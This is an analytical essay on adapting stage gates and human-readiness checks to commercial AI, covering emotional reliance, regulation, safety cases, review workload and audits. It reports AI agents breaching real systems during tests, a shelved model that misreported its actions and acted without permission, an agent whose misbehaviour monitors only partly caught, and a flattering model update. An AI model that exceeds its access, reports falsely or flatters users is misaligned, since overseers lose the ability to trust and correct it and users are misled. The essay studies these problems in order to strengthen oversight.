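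These changes are sound, and in effect they add a gate for behaviour outside the main framework. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for it or say how many worried testers would be enough to delay a launch. A company could settle this by requiring someone who is not responsible for the launch date to answer every serious objection in writing.

### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It has since begun to measure emotional reliance, which it considers harmful when a user's attachment to the model interferes with their relationships, obligations or well-being.

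In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. With some 800 million weekly users, this would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. It also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 97% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. It said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases, and the GPT-5.1 system card included results the following month.

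These scores measure the model's replies, so a reply that encourages a lonely user to call a friend counts as a success whether or not the user calls. Clinicians who graded some of the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who does the grading.

Researchers have to follow users over time to learn what happens to them. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice. Participants who chose to use it more reported greater loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Still, a human factors gate needs this kind of evidence, which concerns the person and covers a period in which habits can form.

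*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, looked for a related problem in 1.5 million existing conversations with Claude. It used an AI model to check them for signs that a user was losing an accurate view of reality or letting Claude make personal judgements for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Users tended to rate conversations with these risks more favourably than others, just as they had favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT. A developer that relies on user ratings to decide what to release may therefore favour models that have this problem.

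### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models must tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, with exceptions for some open models. A deployer can use this information to plan its training, but the rules do not require the developer to test how well people understand it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

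OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this code and California's frontier AI law. It covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address much of it better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which spread across many accounts, but weaker for a model that manipulates its own users. A trial before release could reveal such manipulation, and might have revealed the problem with the flattering update if anyone had measured the right thing.

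Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish an assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's law focuses on catastrophes, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The 2,080 deaths in the chatbot example would not count because they are separate incidents. Both states also have companion chatbot laws that require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Those laws protect users more directly, but they do not require a trial with users before release.

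The legal duties have also led companies to write a second set of documents, in which they may commit to less than in the first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz also describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

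Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An outside auditor could determine whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a developer that never promised to test for over-reliance can pass the audit without doing so.

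## Where stage gates suit commercial AI development and where they do not

Unlike a defence ministry, the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't say who will use it, for what tasks or with what training. Most objections to stage gates in commercial AI are based on this difference, and some are valid.

### What makes a general-purpose model hard to gate

The same model may help a pupil with homework, a nurse with a drug dose and a programmer with a database. A trial with 15 nurses does not show how pupils would use the model, and no company could test every combination of user, task and setting. But almost everyone uses a model through a product, such as a chat window, a coding tool or a hospital system, and each product has typical users and tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of users could test the ten uses in which a wrong answer does the most damage, much as the FDA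 concentrates on critical tasks. Unexpected uses would still go untested.

Releases also come quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and dropped the planned release of its successor that same month. A four-week study of how a chatbot affects its users, like the one by MIT and OpenAI, would barely have finished by then. But the company sets its own schedule. Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle has become too fast and that a version can be skipped without serious loss. For small updates, bounds agreed in advance are more practical than a new trial each time.

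The developer neither trains nor selects its users. Makers of public defibrillators don't either, and the FDA expects them to test their products with untrained people. A lack of training makes the test harder to pass, but the developer can still run it. The developer can also select users to some extent by offering risky functions only to customers it has vetted.

Delay is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research from new security controls, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Delay can also withhold benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version of a health chatbot would prevent 20 more deaths a week than the current one. During a six-week trial before release, 120 people die whom the new version would have saved. If the trial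 leads to a fix that prevents another ten deaths a week, the fix must be in use for 12 weeks to make up for those deaths. If the company replaces the model after eight weeks and the fix does not carry over, the trial has led to more deaths than it prevented.

That calculation requires the figure of 20, which only a study of users could supply. A company that has not measured the benefit has a weak basis for using it to argue against such a study. The company can also run the trial on a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old version.

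Competition is a harder problem because one company cannot remove it alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that companies do not fall behind by being careful. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. Until such a body sets rules that its members follow, a company with a strict gate bears the competitive disadvantage alone.

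The last objection is that developers discover what a model can do after training it, so they seem to have nothing to check it against, whereas an engineer can check a pump against the dose it was specified to deliver. Drug companies also do not fully know what a molecule does until people take it, and regulators still require staged trials. A developer can at least specify results it will not accept, such as users following more than a fifth of planted wrong answers, and can require the new model to do no worse than the old one.

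### What the developer does control

A developer decides whether its chatbot shows sources, whether an agent asks before deleting a file, which settings are on by default, and what employees may do with a model before anyone outside the company sees it. Each decision affects whether people notice errors, and the developer can wait for evidence before making it.

A developer's control over its model weakens when another company builds its own product on the model. It largely ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then alter the model and nobody can recall it. A gate before publication would therefore have to cover everything that later gates would have checked, with less information about users than would have been available at those gates.

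Some developers will have to produce evidence about their commercial models anyway, because defence bodies also buy them. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI built for it. A supplier that uses third-party software must argue that this does not undermine confidence in the result. Before the ministry reuses an existing model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Monthly releases do not in themselves disqualify a supplier.

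A large developer may refuse to hand over the information because one ministry is a small customer. The ministry expects some gaps and says its teams may have to set up extra assurance themselves. Taxpayers would then pay for the tests, and the testers might lack the access they need. But a buyer that can refuse to buy still has more influence than a consumer who accepts the developer's terms.

### The test incidents of 2026

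In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro traced the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing firm, in a report linked from its article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

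Some of the failures were technical, because models got past barriers that engineers had expected to hold. Others were human or organisational. Somebody set up a test wrongly, and no later check caught the mistake. OpenAI had chosen to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

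A readiness review would ask about test staff what a ministry asks about operators:

- Who checks that a test is cut off from real systems, apart from the person who built it?
- Who watches the run at three in the morning, and how many other runs are they watching?
- What can that person stop without asking permission?
- When did the staff last practise stopping a run?
- Do contractors' staff meet the same standard?

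Such a review would probably have caught a missing second check or an unwatched run, since both are visible in a staffing plan. It would have been less likely to catch the gap in network controls that let a model in training reach the internet on 20 September. OpenAI had already been strengthening those controls. Anyone who writes the review questions afterwards also has the benefit of hindsight.

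In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro reports. The count has yet to be tested in court.

OpenAI has since set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November, a stop order could halt further output from research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A drill with planted alerts could measure whether staff can judge an alert correctly in half an hour, at night and after a week of false alarms.

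### Pauses, limits and a shelved release

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times in 2026.

| Period | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra with its full cyber functions open only to a small group | Astra reached the company's Critical threshold |
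| September and early October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | The incident of 20 September |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found that it behaved worse than its predecessor in two respects |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model is rated Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported the restriction in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction was close to a true gate, because OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand and changed the release when the model crossed it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was another, with the previous model as the standard of comparison.

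The two pauses were emergency stops. Stopping after an incident is right, but it doesn't show that a developer would have held back an unsafe system beforehand. Anthropic's six-week delay to training new models is even weaker evidence of this, because the company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not always report truthfully what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz. Users cannot supervise an agent whose reports are false. However, these findings came from tests of the model, so they don't show how often users would have noticed the problems.

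OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it may not have lost its whole investment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. That is a good sign, because a company that holds models back only in a crisis will probably let too many through the rest of the time.

### Safety cases before training continues

On the day news broke that OpenAI was shelving the model, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes moving the gate earlier. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

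Under the OpenAI procedure described in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge is accountable for the safety case, and performance reviews take safety into account. If a new problem could invalidate the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place and expected to revise them.

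This is stronger on paper than the role of the HFI Focus, who has no veto in British defence projects. It also avoids the objection about unknown users. A safety case covers a stated use, and nobody can fully describe how people will use a chatbot, but a company can describe a training run because it knows the tools, the network, the staff on duty and who can stop the work.

The evidence about those staff is the weakest. Under the guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This protects against an engineer being absent, but a tired engineer may acknowledge an alert without understanding it. The company should have to show how well the people on duty handle realistic alerts. In addition, all the leaders with a veto work for the company that wants the model.

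Safety cases for AI are still immature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from established safety engineering and finds limitations in how AI alignment researchers have approached safety cases. Its own case study builds on theoretical sketches. OpenAI says that matching aviation's rigour is difficult because each level of ability brings new complexity.

By 1 December, OpenAI had gone further and proposed that every company prove its safeguards sufficient each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves enforcement open. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity also measures nothing about users. The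 proposed criteria for the first level are more relevant because they focus on whether the model's operation can be monitored. However, a gate would need to test both the software that raises alerts and the people who receive them.

### Whether human review keeps pace

Many plans for AI agents rely on a person checking the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence on whether people keep up. It covers one software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant merged pull requests, which are code changes the company has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

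The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

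Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of the workload. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. In the later period there were about 310 changes, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. Reviewers checked more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

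The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. Automated review may therefore be good enough for much of this work. But He and colleagues point out that these short-term signals can miss hidden defects and outages. The company was also unusually keen on AI, gave its staff unlimited use of the tools, and did not assign the tools at random.

Studies of public code have found similar gaps in review coverage. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most changes made jointly by people and AI close without explicit review, and that changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took people 11.8% more rounds to review than human-written code. A study by He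 and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

Human review is a limited resource, and a gate should account for that. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. If a safety case includes the claim that "a human reviews all output", the people running the gate should ask how many items each reviewer gets in a day and what happens when that number doubles.

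### Adapting the gate

Stage gates for commercial AI should apply to each use instead of to the model. A hospital could approve an AI system for drafting discharge letters on two wards, with no permission to change prescriptions. JSP 936 already ties military AI to approved conditions similarly. The deployer pays most of the cost, which is a serious problem for a small clinic. For common uses, the developer could run one trial and spread the cost across its customers, so that each clinic checks only what differs locally. This arrangement works if error rates in service stay close to those in the trial and logs show few people using the system for unapproved tasks.

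**The developer and deployer should divide the duties.** The developer can test its standard interface with ordinary users, disclose known weaknesses, provide a reliable way to stop the system and give notice of changes. The deployer can choose the task, train and schedule staff, and watch how they use the system. Each may assume the other has tested whether people catch errors. A shared register that names one owner for every assumption about people reduces that risk. The developer's work will raise the price, and the deployer's will take staff time. An auditor could pick five assumptions at random and ask for the owner and test result of each. If two of the five have neither, the parties are not following the division of duties in their contract.

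**Staged access lets developers measure effects on users.** A developer can release a new version to a small share of users first, and in a large product even a small share produces a lot of evidence. Suppose the old version leads to serious over-reliance in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the new version raises this to 1.5 in 10,000. A trial with 15 people would almost certainly not detect the increase. A million independent conversations with each version would produce about 100 cases with the old version and 150 with the new, a difference roughly three times the normal random variation.

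Logs record what people typed but not what they did next, so the developer also has to follow up a sample of consenting users. Preference ratings can't replace this follow-up, as the flattering version of ChatGPT showed. The developer pays for the follow-up and the delay, while the first users bear more of the risk. These users should know they are using a trial version and be able to leave. To show that staging works, the developer would have to publish how often an early stage led it to change or withdraw a version, and how many serious problems appeared only after full release.

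Stage gates with human readiness criteria suit commercial AI best when agents are used inside the developer's own company, because the developer knows the staff, chooses the tasks and controls the equipment. OpenAI already requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra. Yalim and Handley would pair such a test of the model with a test of the people working with it.

OpenAI's experience with an earlier agent that worked for long periods shows why both the monitor and its users need testing. Before letting staff use the agent again, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which it had misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what it missed to be of low severity. But when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. A test of the users would measure how often they let a session continue after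 a justified alarm.

The developer bears the whole burden, mainly in engineers' time and slower internal work. It would be evidence of success if staff stopped planted incidents within the time allowed, and if the share of important changes that get a thorough human review didn't fall as the agents produced more.

Developers can bring in outside auditors, as OpenAI did on 16 November 2026 when it signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it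 is unfavourable.

Altman had promised outsiders the same access as an employee, and this falls short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships, as reported in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The restriction matters especially for human factors because an auditor can learn about a model from its code, but has to talk to people to learn that they are exhausted, ignore alerts or have given up objecting.

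The announced assessments also concentrate on models and safeguards. None is described as a study of whether ChatGPT's users rely on it too much, or whether OpenAI has enough people to check its agents' work. Auditing requires the developer to give up staff time and some secrecy. If the developer also pays the auditors directly, they have a reason to report favorably, so it would be better to fund audits through a levy on all large developers. The best evidence that auditing works would be a public record of what auditors found that the company had missed, and which decisions it changed as a result.

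### A consumer chatbot and a hospital agent

How well these adaptations work depends heavily on the product. The example below is an invented agent that reads patients' notes and drafts medication changes for a doctor to approve.

| | Consumer chatbot | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Almost anyone, including people in distress | Named groups of doctors |
| Task | Whatever people ask | Drafting medicine changes on certain wards |
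| Training | None | The hospital can require it |
| Who holds the gate | The developer | The hospital, using the developer's evidence and its own |
| Main test | Staged release, with a follow-up of consenting users | Simulated shifts with planted errors |
| If it goes wrong | Return to the previous version | Go back to the old procedure, which staff have kept practising |

For the chatbot, the developer could select a few uses with a high potential for harm, such as medical advice and conversations with people in crisis, and state in advance the user outcomes required for release. For example, the share of users who seek the right level of medical care should be no lower than with the previous version or an ordinary web search. This would gate the most dangerous foreseeable uses, and the developer would have to find the others through monitoring. The company that profits from the release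 would still decide whether to release, so outside audit matters more here than for the hospital agent.

The hospital can run something close to a defence gate. Suppose the agent drafts 400 medicine changes a day and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one properly, which adds up to more than 13 hours of work. If the doctors have six hours between them, they can check 180 and will skim or skip the rest. A test of the agent's accuracy would not reveal this. The hospital could start with fewer wards, hire more doctors, or limit the agent to the 180 cases where a draft is most useful. It should then plant occasional wrong drafts, as the drone unit did with flags, and record how many the doctors catch.

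If the developer updates the underlying model, the hospital needs a contract that lets it keep the tested version while it checks the new one. The developer will not want to support old versions forever, and an old version may have security flaws, so the contract should let the hospital keep the old version for a limited period that is long enough for a short user trial.

A ministry buying a similar agent to plan supply deliveries would follow the same steps, but it may run the agent on an isolated network that the developer has never tested. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to analyse and address such differences. An enemy may also feed the agent false information, so a trial with accurate data and rested staff would test only some of the conditions the ministry's planners may face.
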